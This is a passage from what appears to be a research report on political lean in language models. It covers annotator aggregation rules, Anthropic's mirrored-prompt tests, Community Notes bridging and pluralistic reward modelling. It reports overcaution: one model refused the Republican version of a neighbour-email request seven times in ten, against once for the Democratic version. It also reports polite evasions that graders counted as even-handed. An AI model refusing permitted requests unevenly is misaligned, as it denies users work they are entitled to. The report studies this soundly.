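Developers' decisions also affect how models answer political questions. Brookings, a research institute, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. This is some evidence that annotators' opinions are not the main influence on every model, though a quiz forces a choice that a chatbot might avoid in conversation.

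In PARETO, GPT 5.4's default answers leaned liberal by 0.12, but its answers leaned by only 0.01 when the researchers asked for both sides. Its training had therefore left it able to write an answer that conservatives accept. Most of its measured lean came from how it answered when nobody specified a format, which a one-line instruction could change.

Together, these results make it likely that annotators are one of several sources of political lean, and often not the largest. None of these studies estimates how much each source contributes in a current commercial model. To estimate that, researchers would have to vary both the base model and the annotators' politics in the same experiment and compare their effects on approval from each side.

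### Training and testing without annotators

Since much of the lean may come from elsewhere, some developers try to remove it without asking politically divided annotators. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), the company trains its Claude models to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigor. It does this through what it calls character training, which rewards answers that reflect a chosen set of values and traits. Instructions in the system prompt, text the model receives at the start of every conversation, reinforce this.

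Fortune (2025) reported that, under some of those instructions, Claude should avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that the people who hold it would agree with the description. This standard is close to Stray's question about whether an answer fairly represents the rater's own view, but during training the company or its models judge the answer, not people who hold the view.

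Another approach, consistency training, rewards a model for responding alike to prompts that differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) applies the idea to politics, where the obvious test is a pair of mirrored requests, one from each side. A grader only has to check whether the model treated the two requests equally, so nobody has to decide which side is right or how many annotators each side should have.

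A model's answers can be consistent and still be poor. Suppose a model writes an essay for a higher minimum wage that scores 0.9 for quality and an essay against it that scores 0.5. Raising the second essay to 0.9 closes the gap, but so does lowering the first to 0.5 or refusing both requests. A reward based only on the gap rewards all three outcomes equally. The developer needs to add a term for quality, just as maximum equal approval needs the Pareto frontier to rule out answers that both sides dislike equally.

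Mirrored requests can also be used to test models. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes Anthropic's version of the test, which has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, strengthens healthcare, and the other for an argument that the law weakens it. An AI grader checks whether the answers are equally detailed and engaged. The test also measures how well a model acknowledges opposing views and how often it refuses.

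In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, according to Fortune. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. OpenAI, which had its own test, said GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its earlier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). By April 2026, Anthropic was reporting 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

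*Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an audit by the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that the October 2026 post gives scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The audit found no statement of the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error for these scores, so they may not be comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a smaller change, calling the model "slightly more even-handed on political prompts" than Opus 5.

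The Stochastic Parrot also ran its own test with 36 mirrored pairs. One AI judge from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 and Haiku 5.5 on 34, and another rated each model even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82%. The test did detect differences elsewhere. When the site repeated a request for an email to a neighbor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times out of ten and the Democratic version once.

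A high score on mirrored requests does not guarantee that both sides will approve of a model's answers equally. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, yet Grok 4.1's answers in PARETO leaned left on some issues and right on others, and both sides liked them less than the balanced answers. GPT-5 scored 23 points higher than Llama 4, but GPT 5.4 and Llama Maverick had similar liberal leans in PARETO. The different model versions may explain part of this, but the tasks also differ. A model can argue well for either side on request but still answer an open question with facts and arguments that one side prefers.

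People mostly seem to ask open questions. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics, and that most people wanted information, such as where candidates stood on an issue. In less prominent contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures, they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote. Many of those contests have no obvious pair of mirrored prompts, so a test would have to check which considerations the model raised and left out.

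When an AI grader replaces annotators, its standard also settles questions on which they might have disagreed. When Anthropic repeated part of its 2025 test with GPT-5 as the grader, the results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed although one of them, while polite and neutral, hadn't done what the user asked. Political camps could disagree about whether a polite evasion counts as equal treatment, and annotators did not vote on it.

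A developer could combine the two approaches by training with mirrored prompts, which are cheap to write and grade, and then asking people from both sides whether they approve of the model's ordinary answers. Stray and colleagues suggest making the second step cheaper by building synthetic survey respondents and checking them against PARETO's real participants. If the synthetic respondents predicted accurately enough, they could also supply the reward for training on cross-group approval.

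### US federal requirements

In the United States, neutrality is also a condition of selling language models to the federal government. President Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" in July 2025. That December, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies carry out the president's policies, issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The guidance requires models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and tells developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

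Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their internal rules, according to Government Executive (2025). In May, the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter explaining how its buyers should apply the two principles. *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bans no particular model and mainly requires vendors to provide information.

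The guidance contains no measure like equal approval or a paired-prompt score. The word "intentionally" also leaves open how it applies to an unplanned political lean. The rule would clearly cover a developer who deliberately rewarded conservative or liberal arguments, but a developer who averaged the judgments of an unbalanced pool, or built a reward model on a base model that already leaned, could produce the same answers without intending to.

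## Moral questions and disputed facts

Under the federal guidance, models should be both truth-seeking and neutral. These aims can conflict when many people on one side reject something true, because an answer that both sides accept may have to leave it out. This problem did not arise in the minimum wage example, which left open which side was right.

### A true answer and a vague one

Suppose a user asks whether violent crime in a city rose last year, and police records correctly show that it fell by 8%. A developer asks 100 annotators to rate three answers. "True" gives the figure and its source, "Vague" says only that crime trends are complicated, and "False" says that crime rose. Annotators who trust the police figures rate the answers at 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10. Annotators who doubt the figures rate them at 0.20, 0.60 and 0.85.

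| Rule | Winner if 60 trust the figures and 40 doubt them | Winner if 40 trust them and 60 doubt them |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | True (0.65) | Vague (0.60) |
| Reliability weights | True (0.95) | False (0.85) |
| Intercept score, groups weighted equally | Vague (0.60) | Vague (0.60) |
| Maximin | Vague (0.60) | Vague (0.60) |

In the first pool, "True" has a mean rating of 0.65 and "Vague" has 0.60, so averaging selects "True". Under bridging, "True" has an intercept score of 0.575, the average of 0.95 and 0.20, and ranks below "Vague".

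Averaging does better here only because most of the annotators are right. It selects "True" when more than about 53% of them trust the figures. In the second pool, the mean rating of "True" falls to 0.50, below even that of "False", at 0.55. Reliability weighting does worst in that pool. If the annotators split on half of the questions used to estimate their accuracy, it gives the 40 who are right a weight of zero, as it did group 2 earlier, and selects the false answer.

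Coyne notes that reasoning in the style of Condorcet, the 18th-century voting theorist, can justify majority labels on objective facts. If 101 annotators judge independently, the majority is right about 98% of the time when each annotator is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time when each is right 40% of the time. These figures also do not apply to annotators who took a belief from the same politicians or news outlets, because their judgments are not independent.

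In this example, bridging favors the wrong answer only narrowly if the developer uses the intercept score. With a β of 10 and three equally likely answers at the start, the trained policy would answer "Vague" 48% of the time, "True" 38% and "False" 14%. "True" would score highest if the doubters rated it just above 0.25 instead of 0.20, and a version that also explained how the police count crimes might get that rating. Under maximin, the doubters would have to rate it above 0.60, so better writing is much less likely to be enough.

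An answer can also win by false balance, presenting two claims as equally well supported when the evidence favors one. Suppose a fourth answer gives equal space to the police figures and to the claim that crime rose, and both groups rate it 0.70. It beats "True" under both bridging rules, and also under averaging, even in the pool where most people trust the figures.

### The veto objection

Critics of bridging object that it lets a hostile group block a true statement by refusing to approve of it. For example, in the simple case of the Community Notes formula described earlier, where raters are evenly split between two viewpoints, a note needs an average rating of about 0.80 to appear. Even if every supporter rates it 1, its opponents must rate it about 0.60 on average. If the opponents all rate it 0, the overall average is 0.50 and the note stays hidden.

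The disputed count in the Los Angeles mayoral election is a real example. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* traces the claim to an automated news feed that added some candidates' votes a minute before it added Pratt's. Someone took a screenshot during that minute. Pratt had received 21,870 votes, more than either main rival, and a federal prosecutor from the Trump administration called the claim false.

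DiResta found 60 proposed notes on 29 posts with about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, and none of them appeared. Most had plenty of ratings, so the cause was disagreement among raters. Eight other notes argued that the claim was true. The requirement that blocked the corrections blocked these too, which kept X from endorsing the rumor.

Raters' support for a note seems to depend heavily on whom it corrects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, estimated the slant of notes from 135 million ratings. About 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress slanted one way, and about 95% of notes on posts by Democratic members slanted the other. Notes correcting politicians therefore usually start with more support from one side than the other, whether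 or not they are accurate.

### Whether scrutiny rewards evidence

Defenders of bridging reply that opponents are also the people most likely to check a note's sources, so writers need sound evidence to win them over. Several findings fit this. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study in which a link to an outside source made the odds of a "helpful" rating 2.33 times as high. In the same study, links to highly biased sources on either side made notes seem less helpful. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), 7% of notes with "helpful" status cite professional fact-checkers, compared with 1% of notes with "not helpful" status.

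Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that US notes citing professional fact-checks reached "helpful" status more often than average. Of these notes, 26.9% reached it when the writer was right-leaning and 17.6% when the writer was left-leaning. Left-leaning contributors cite fact-checks more often, so raters may be more impressed when a right-leaning contributor does. But writers may save fact-checks for the clearest cases, in which a note would have been rated helpful anyway.

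Wack and Warren (2026) test this more directly in *Fact-check?*. They collected posts that X users had asked Grok to verify and treated Grok's labels as correct. Among posts for which someone had written a note, X displayed a note on 27.5% of those Grok labeled false and 15.5% of those it labeled true. Raters therefore favored warranted corrections, but by less than two to one.

Grok's mistakes probably make this difference look smaller than it is. Wack and Warren cite an earlier test on 188 posts in which Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so much of the uncertainty comes from the posts themselves.

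### How accurate published notes are

If scrutiny works, the notes that appear should be accurate, and most seem to be. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) cites a study that found notes on vaccine misinformation accurate 97% of the time. UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 49% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes in its sample cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed research, 44% cited moderately credible ones such as major news outlets, and 7% cited blogs, tabloids or similar sources.

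Other checks are less favorable. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) used language models to assess notes on health. Their assessments contradicted a "helpful" verdict on correctness in 14.0% of cases and on relevance in 11.7%. The models can also be wrong, but a note can clearly win approval even when its source doesn't support it.

Among posts in Wack and Warren's data with a displayed note and a clear verdict from Grok, Grok had judged about 19% true. In over a third of those cases, the note added context or corrected a detail without disputing the main claim. That leaves an estimated 12% of posts on which the note and Grok contradicted each other, and Grok will have been wrong about some of them.

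These estimates cover different subjects and use different methods, so they don't show whether accuracy has changed over time, but they do suggest that approval from both sides is useful evidence of accuracy on X. Training a model to win that approval could make it less reliable evidence, for the reasons given earlier.

### Accurate notes that never appear

The main drawback of bridging is that it keeps X from showing many notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 12.0% of notes calling a post misleading reached "helpful" status, and that notes about elections did worse than other notes from the same weeks.

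| Election | Election notes that reached "helpful" status | All notes from the same period |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

For notes about scams and impersonation, the figure was 39%. But these percentages include inaccurate notes, and writers may produce more bad notes during elections. Measuring how often bridging hides accurate notes requires first judging which notes are accurate.

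The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit critical of X, did this before the 2024 US election. CCDH (2024) says that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation never appear. Euronews (2024) reports that accurate notes were missing from 209 of 283 misleading posts, so the 74% is a share of posts. A post can attract several notes, so the share of accurate notes that stay hidden could be different.

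de la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most votes from the same election. They considered 11 accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. Notes with the most votes are likely to be the most contested, so this sample probably overstates the problem for political notes in general. DiResta's case, in which none of 51 accurate notes appeared, is more extreme still.

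Coverage of politics was also low in Wack and Warren's more recent data, from early 2026. Of the questioned posts about politics, 20.2% had at least one proposed note, but only 2.7% displayed one. For posts about technology, the shares were 15.2% and 5.1%. Among posts with a proposed note, political posts were therefore less than half as likely as technology posts to display one (about 13% compared with 34%). Some of the proposed notes defended the post as accurate, and X never displays those.

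In October 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard reported that 93.1% of the false claims it found about the midterm elections carried no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The article doesn't say how many of those posts had accurate notes waiting for approval, so the figure measures the program's coverage, not the strength of the veto.

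Opposition is only one reason notes don't appear. Many never get enough ratings. People may also write fewer notes on contested subjects. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that controversial posts received relatively fewer notes after X began rewarding contributors for matching the final outcome.

The way a note is written may also matter. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the think tank R Street of data up to March 2026, found that X displayed 15.8% of AI-written notes on politics and 5.7% of human-written ones. AI writers choose which posts to write notes on, which could explain some of the gap. If better sources and calmer wording explain the rest, some opponents can be persuaded, and the veto is weaker than the Los Angeles case suggests.

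X could show more Community Notes by lowering its threshold, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe how much content to leave unresolved as a design choice. But de la Fuente and colleagues suspect that people trust the program partly because it shows notes sparingly, and that showing more could reduce that trust. They cite research showing that people across the political spectrum trust Community Notes more than simple warning labels, mainly because the notes explain the context.

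A chatbot doesn't have X's option of showing nothing. If training penalizes the true answer, the model will give another one, usually the vague one in the crime example. A developer could avoid this by first using the separate accuracy check described earlier to exclude answers that contradict good evidence or omit the fact the user asked for. The developer would then use bridging to choose among the rest. Both camps would influence how the model explains the crime figures, but not whether it gives them.

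The accuracy check needs a category for unsettled questions because professional fact-checkers often disagree. The check also gives power to whoever runs it. That power seems easier to defend when the check covers a published crime count than when it covers a prediction of how a higher minimum wage would affect employment, on which economists disagree.

### Fairness and agreement

An accuracy check can't settle whether abortion is wrong or how much a country owes to refugees. On such questions it helps to ask annotators whether an answer is fair, as Stray proposes, separately from whether they agree with its verdict. An annotator might rate an answer in favor of a higher minimum wage at 0.2 for agreement but 0.7 for fairness, because it states the objections accurately before rejecting them. A single approval rating mixes the two, so a reward model trained on it may learn to penalize verdicts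 when annotators were really objecting to a caricature of their view.

The wording of the question also determines what kind of judgment annotators give. Coyne contrasts asking whether most people would find an answer offensive with asking whether the system should be able to produce it. Annotators can answer the first question by reporting what their community thinks, even if they disagree. To answer the second, they have to make the decision themselves. A developer who pools answers to both would be mixing reports of community opinion with annotators' own decisions about what the system should be able to produce.

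Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions and choosing a method for each. An answer about the death penalty, for example, may contain a claim about deterrence, a view on whether the state may kill, and a description of what opponents believe. Experts could check the claim about deterrence. Developers could use a representative sample of the public, or a bridging rule, to judge how the answer handles the moral question. Opponents of the death penalty are the best judges of whether the answer describes their reasons correctly.

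### When groups judge harm differently

Groups not defined by politics can also judge harm differently, as men and women did in Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings.

A modest difference of this kind can change a label. Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men consider a joke about women harmful. In a pool that is 70% male, 49% of annotators call it harmful, so a majority vote labels it harmless. In an evenly split pool, 55% do, and the label reverses. Neither group has made a careless mistake, and hiring more annotators in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in the label.

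The right choice for the developer depends on the annotators' role. If they are extending the company's policy, Coyne sees little reason to adjust for group membership. If they are providing evidence of harm, women may know more about how such jokes affect women, which is a reason to give their judgments more weight. If they are representing the public, those with more at stake may deserve more say. Each of these arguments needs its own defense, since a group can be wrong about what harms it.

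### A minority's basic interests

The choice of rule matters most when an answer is about whether some people should have something they can hardly do without. Suppose a user asks whether landlords should be allowed to turn away members of a small religious group. Ten of the 100 annotators belong to the group. "Protect" says landlords should not refuse tenants because of their religion, "Permit" says the choice is up to the landlord, and "Summary" gives the arguments for both without a verdict. The ratings are again invented.

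| Answer | Majority (90) | Minority (10) | Mean rating | Intercept score, groups weighted equally | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Summary | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Permit | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

Averaging selects "Permit", although the people who would lose their homes rate it at 0.05. Both bridging rules select "Protect". Bridging lets a group block an answer, which protects a minority from the majority here but blocked a true answer in the crime example.

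However, the protection weakens as the majority becomes more hostile. If the majority rated "Protect" at 0.20, maximin would select "Summary". The protection also works only if the developer counts the religious minority as a separate group. If the developer instead compared two political parties, each with 10% religious minority members, "Permit" would have an approval score of 0.73 in both parties and win under every rule.

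Asking about fairness wouldn't resolve this case, because members of the minority might agree that "Summary" describes their position accurately and still object that it treats their access to housing as an open question.

### Majority view, impartial summary and firm principle

A developer could aim for the majority's verdict ("Permit" in the housing example), an impartial summary of the dispute ("Summary"), or an answer that follows a fixed principle whatever the annotators think ("Protect").

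Supporters of majority rule can say that people disagree about morality and somebody has to decide. Majority rule gives each person an equal say and doesn't require any expert or company to be wiser than everyone else. Coyne adds that people have more reason to accept a defeat when they have a chance to win votes on other issues. Polarization weakens this argument. If ten questions each divide the public 60–40 and opinions on them are unrelated, a given person has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the minority on all ten. In a polarized public, the same 40% could lose every time. Paid annotators are also rarely a representative sample, so their majority view may differ from the public's.

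The argument for an impartial summary is that a widely used model shouldn't steer people's political opinions. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that some neutrality is essential for limiting manipulation, though they consider full neutrality unattainable and not always desirable. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief on the same work, points out that moderate opinions are political positions too, so the midpoint between left and right is not neutral. A developer also has to decide which questions get a two-sided answer. Few people would want a model to summarize the case for slavery alongside the case against it, but people disagree along political lines about which questions are settled.

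Defenders of firm principles argue that some interests are too important to depend on approval. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as trumps, which normally override a policy even when it would benefit most people. On this view, annotators' opinions about the religious group are the wrong kind of evidence, because whether its members may be refused housing shouldn't depend on which annotators a developer recruited. A principle is also predictable, and people can read and criticize it, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model.

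Deciding who chooses the principles is difficult. A developer could borrow them from law. US federal law, for example, generally forbids landlords to refuse tenants because of their religion. But laws differ between countries, and some have violated people's rights. A developer could instead look for principles that opposing camps both support, as Collective Constitutional AI did. Applying those principles even where a particular answer is unpopular would protect individual cases from later swings in approval.

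That works only when the camps agree on whose basic interests are at stake. Opponents of abortion appeal to the life of the fetus, and supporters appeal to a woman's control over her own body. Any firm principle would favor one side. An impartial summary avoids this, but PARETO found that conservatives approved of balanced answers on abortion much less than of conservative ones. A developer who still uses the summary can't justify it by saying both sides are satisfied. The better justification is that the model should not decide the question for its users, which is a moral position that some annotators will reject.

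## Choosing the groups, and whether one reward model is enough

Every aggregation rule's result depends on whom the developer recruits. With averaging, recruitment determines which side has the majority. With reliability weighting, it can also determine whose judgments everyone else's are measured against. The bridging rules for known groups ignore how many annotators each group has, but their results still depend on which members of each group take part.

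In the running example, group 2 rates "Balanced" at 0.65. Suppose half of its members are moderates who rate it at 0.80, and half are firm opponents of any increase who rate it at 0.50. If the developer's advertisement attracts four firm opponents for every moderate, group 2's approval will appear to be 0.56. With four moderates for every firm opponent, it will appear to be 0.74. Giving groups 1 and 2 equal weight corrects neither error, because both errors come from the mix of people recruited within group 2.

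Quotas help only with characteristics the developer measures. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, matched 1,208 paid online participants to the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Such a pool could still contain too many activists from each party.

### Four ways to define the groups

| Basis for the groups | What the developer must collect | Main weakness |
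|---|---|---|
| Party | One answer per person | People in one party disagree on many issues |
| Side on each issue | One answer per person per issue | The wording of the question decides who is on which side |
| Demographics | Age, gender, religion and so on | People with the same background often disagree |
| Factors inferred from ratings | Many ratings per person | A factor may not match any real group |

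PARETO groups people by the side they take on each issue, so its results depend on how the researchers worded 20 questions. For gun control, Stray and colleagues found three common versions of the question in past polls. One asked whether protecting gun rights or controlling gun violence matters more, another asked whether people favor stricter gun laws, and the third asked whether protecting the right to own guns or controlling gun ownership matters more. They based their question on the third, partly because pollsters had used it in 39 surveys. A gun owner who wants stricter background checks could fall on different sides depending on the version.

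Demographic groups are easy to check and explain. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani recommend using these groups to define and audit a population, not to assume what its members think. A model that receives only a label such as "woman, 65, Catholic" may exaggerate how much such people differ from others. Wu and Bodhwani therefore suggest testing models on questions where the groups mostly agree.

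Inferred factors, such as the viewpoint in Community Notes, need no personal data and can reveal divisions that nobody thought to ask about. But a factor can predict ratings well without matching a stable value or community. Wu and Bodhwani propose checking whether the factor reappears in a new sample of the data, whether it works on new questions, and whether it predicts ratings better than a few simple facts about each person.

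### Minorities outvoted in both groups

Party labels work badly on issues that cut across the liberal-conservative divide, as labor unions and the death penalty did in PARETO. Suppose there are two parties of equal size, and 75% of each party's members support unions while 25% oppose them. A user asks whether the workers at a warehouse should form a union. Supporters and opponents rate the three types of answer as groups 1 and 2 did in the running example.

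| Answer | Party A | Party B | Union supporters | Union opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Against | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

When the groups are parties, maximin selects "For", and both parties appear to approve of it equally. Each party's approval score is the average of its members' ratings, so union supporters outweigh opponents in both parties. With this grouping, "For" wins whenever more than about 69% of each party supports unions, which is also the threshold under plain averaging. Maximin selects "Balanced" when the groups are instead the sides on the issue.

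The Community Notes model could fail in the same way. If its single viewpoint number mostly reflects party politics, it can't predict who likes "For" on this question. Without penalties, "For" would get a slant of about zero and an intercept score of 0.70, as if everyone mildly approved of it.

Asking about each issue can also miss a minority. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. People with limited mobility might be on both sides and want exemptions that few others on either side have considered. To find such a minority, a developer could look for people within each side who dislike the same answers.

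Finer groups make this easier but leave fewer people in each. Five yes-or-no characteristics define 32 groups, so with 1,000 annotators, groups would average about 31 members. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, the approval score for a group of that size would have a standard error of about 0.05. Maximin is especially sensitive to this error because it depends on the lowest score. If all 32 groups approved of an answer equally, the lowest measured score would typically be about 0.11 too low. As a remedy, Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling, which moves the estimates for small groups toward those for the wider population.

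A reward model can also predict the whole population's preferences well while getting every group wrong. In one of their examples, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size prefer an answer. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% right but is off by 60 points for each group. A developer who uses bridging therefore needs to check the predictions for each group separately.

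### More than two groups

The rules for two groups extend to three or more, but the number of groups can then change the winner. This can happen when the developer uses the intercept score with equal weight for each group and divides group 2 into smaller groups that all give the same ratings.

| Groups made from group 2 | For | Balanced | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
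| 3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

With three such groups, "Against" wins, although nobody has changed their mind. Wu and Bodhwani warn about this effect of equal weights. Maximin avoids it, because adding identical groups doesn't change the lowest score.

But maximin gives a lot of power to a group with extreme demands. Suppose five more annotators join as a third group that wants the government to take over all private companies. They rate an answer supporting the takeover at 0.90 and every other answer at 0.05, while groups 1 and 2 rate the takeover answer at 0.10. The takeover answer's lowest approval score is 0.10, compared with 0.05 for "Balanced", so maximin selects it even though 100 of the 105 annotators reject it. The product rule would still select "Balanced".

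A developer could refuse to count very small groups, but then needs a cutoff. Stray and colleagues compare choosing the cutoff to how Wikipedia editors decide which positions are "fringe". They suggest proportionally representative clustering. If the developer wants to divide n people into k sides, this method guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people.

With 100 annotators and two sides, the cutoff is 50, so group 2, with 40 members, would have no guarantee. With three sides, the cutoff is 34 and both groups qualify. The religious minority of ten in the housing example would need ten sides to qualify. Whoever chooses the number of sides therefore decides how small a group can be and still qualify. Qualifying also depends only on how many people hold a position, so a large group with extreme demands would qualify. Stray and colleagues accept that some positions,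 such as incitement to imminent violence, don't deserve representation however many people support them.

Giving equal weight to groups of different sizes needs justification. If a question divides people 95–5, each member of the smaller group has 19 times the influence of a member of the larger one. Stray and colleagues argue that smaller groups often have less social power, so equal weight counteracts a common imbalance. They add that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. But a small group can be powerful, as the very rich are in a dispute over taxing wealth. The researchers allow other choices, such as approval in proportion to each side's size.

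### Other countries

PARETO covers only the United States, and its sides don't transfer easily to other countries. Its gun control question mentions the Second Amendment, which has no equivalent in most of them, and a country with five large parties may not divide into two camps. Stray and colleagues suggest finding the issues and sides from opinion surveys or votes in a legislature.

Gudiño-Rosero groups lawmakers by how they align with one another, then measures what share of the resulting factions a statement covers. In one example, the factions have 5, 4, 2 and 2 members, and a statement covers the two largest. Its coverage is 0.5, although those two factions contain 9 of the 13 lawmakers.

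Country averages also have limits, because a model can match a country's dominant opinion and still miss the disagreement within it. Wu and Bodhwani found four papers that measured how many of a population's viewpoints a model's answers cover, but none did so separately by country or subgroup.

### A range of scores for each answer

These difficulties come from combining everyone's judgments into one score, which some researchers argue developers shouldn't do at all. Group 1 rates "For" at 0.90 and group 2 rates it at 0.10. A single score of 0.50 is 0.40 away from each group's rating, and any other score is even further from one of them.

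The smallest departure from a single score is distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. It keeps one reward model but gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the range has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and training assumes that

P(an annotator prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 0.5 higher and both standard deviations are 0.1, the predicted share who prefer A is 99.98%. If both are 0.5, it is 76%. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can show two peaks, one for each camp.

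The researchers also calculate how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between answers rather than from the spread of scores for a single answer. With the first version, the share was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 when they combined the two. A developer can therefore treat a low share as a sign that the data mix different standards, even if no record shows which annotator used which standard.

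To make the reward model more cautious, they then scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range. With this scoring, the second version preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time instead of 32%, and its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66%. The ordinary pooled reward model described earlier preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, so the improvement came from the cautious scoring and not from the range alone.

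In the running example, the bottom 1% of the range for "For" is 0.10, so this rule gives the same result as maximin without needing group labels. It also shares maximin's weakness. In the crime example, people who doubt the police figures rate the true answer at 0.20, so a cautious reward model would score the vague one higher.

However, comparisons don't fully determine the ranges, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this by adding two coarse labels as reference points, and reports that the method still works with half of that extra data.

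A range also doesn't record who holds which view. Suppose the developer adds a better-written version of "For" that all 100 annotators rate 0.05 higher than the original. The method treats the two answers' scores as unrelated, so even with the correct range for each answer, it predicts that only 76% of annotators prefer the new version.

### A reward model for each cluster

Separate reward models for like-minded annotators can preserve that information. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a method that assigns annotators to reward models, searching for the combination of assignments and models that makes the recorded choices most probable. It then trains a policy for each group of annotators. MaxMin-RLHF also assigns annotators to reward models, but uses those models to train a single policy.

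If there are too few clusters, people who disagree share a reward model that fits none of them well, but if there are too many, each reward model has too little data. Park and colleagues reduce the data shortage by learning a common set of features from all annotators' data.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, clustered 21 annotators by their choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Their model learned a list of 16 numbers to represent each annotator, and they grouped the annotators into two clusters by the similarity of these lists. A single reward model predicted 52.1% of choices correctly, while the reward models for the two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

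Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so all three models had learned little. The comparison also lacks a test with randomly formed clusters, which would show whether the grouping itself helped. An earlier run, with eight numbers per annotator, gives a reason to doubt that it did. The highest similarity the researchers mention was 0.80, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the most similar pair among 21 lists of eight random numbers would typically score about the same. Shashidhar and colleagues call the work preliminary. It concerns taste in summaries, so it is weak evidence on whether clustering would work for political camps, whose judgments should be easier to tell apart.

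Training a separate policy for each person would avoid grouping people at all. *Toward Deployable Pluralistic Alignment in Robotics* argues that such policies are hard to validate and scale, and unreliable when each person gives little feedback, so it proposes a limited number of shared policies. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) instead trains one model to infer a new person's preferences from a few example choices. The developer then doesn't need to store many reward models, but would still have to check how the model behaves for each kind of person.

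### Ensembles that match the split

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues train several reward models without knowing which annotator gave which judgment. Each reward model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that prefer the first answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it.

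Two reward models are enough for the running example. One ranks "For" first, "Balanced" second and "Against" last, and has a weight of 0.6. The other has the reverse ranking and a weight of 0.4. Together they split 60–40 on every pair, as the annotators do.

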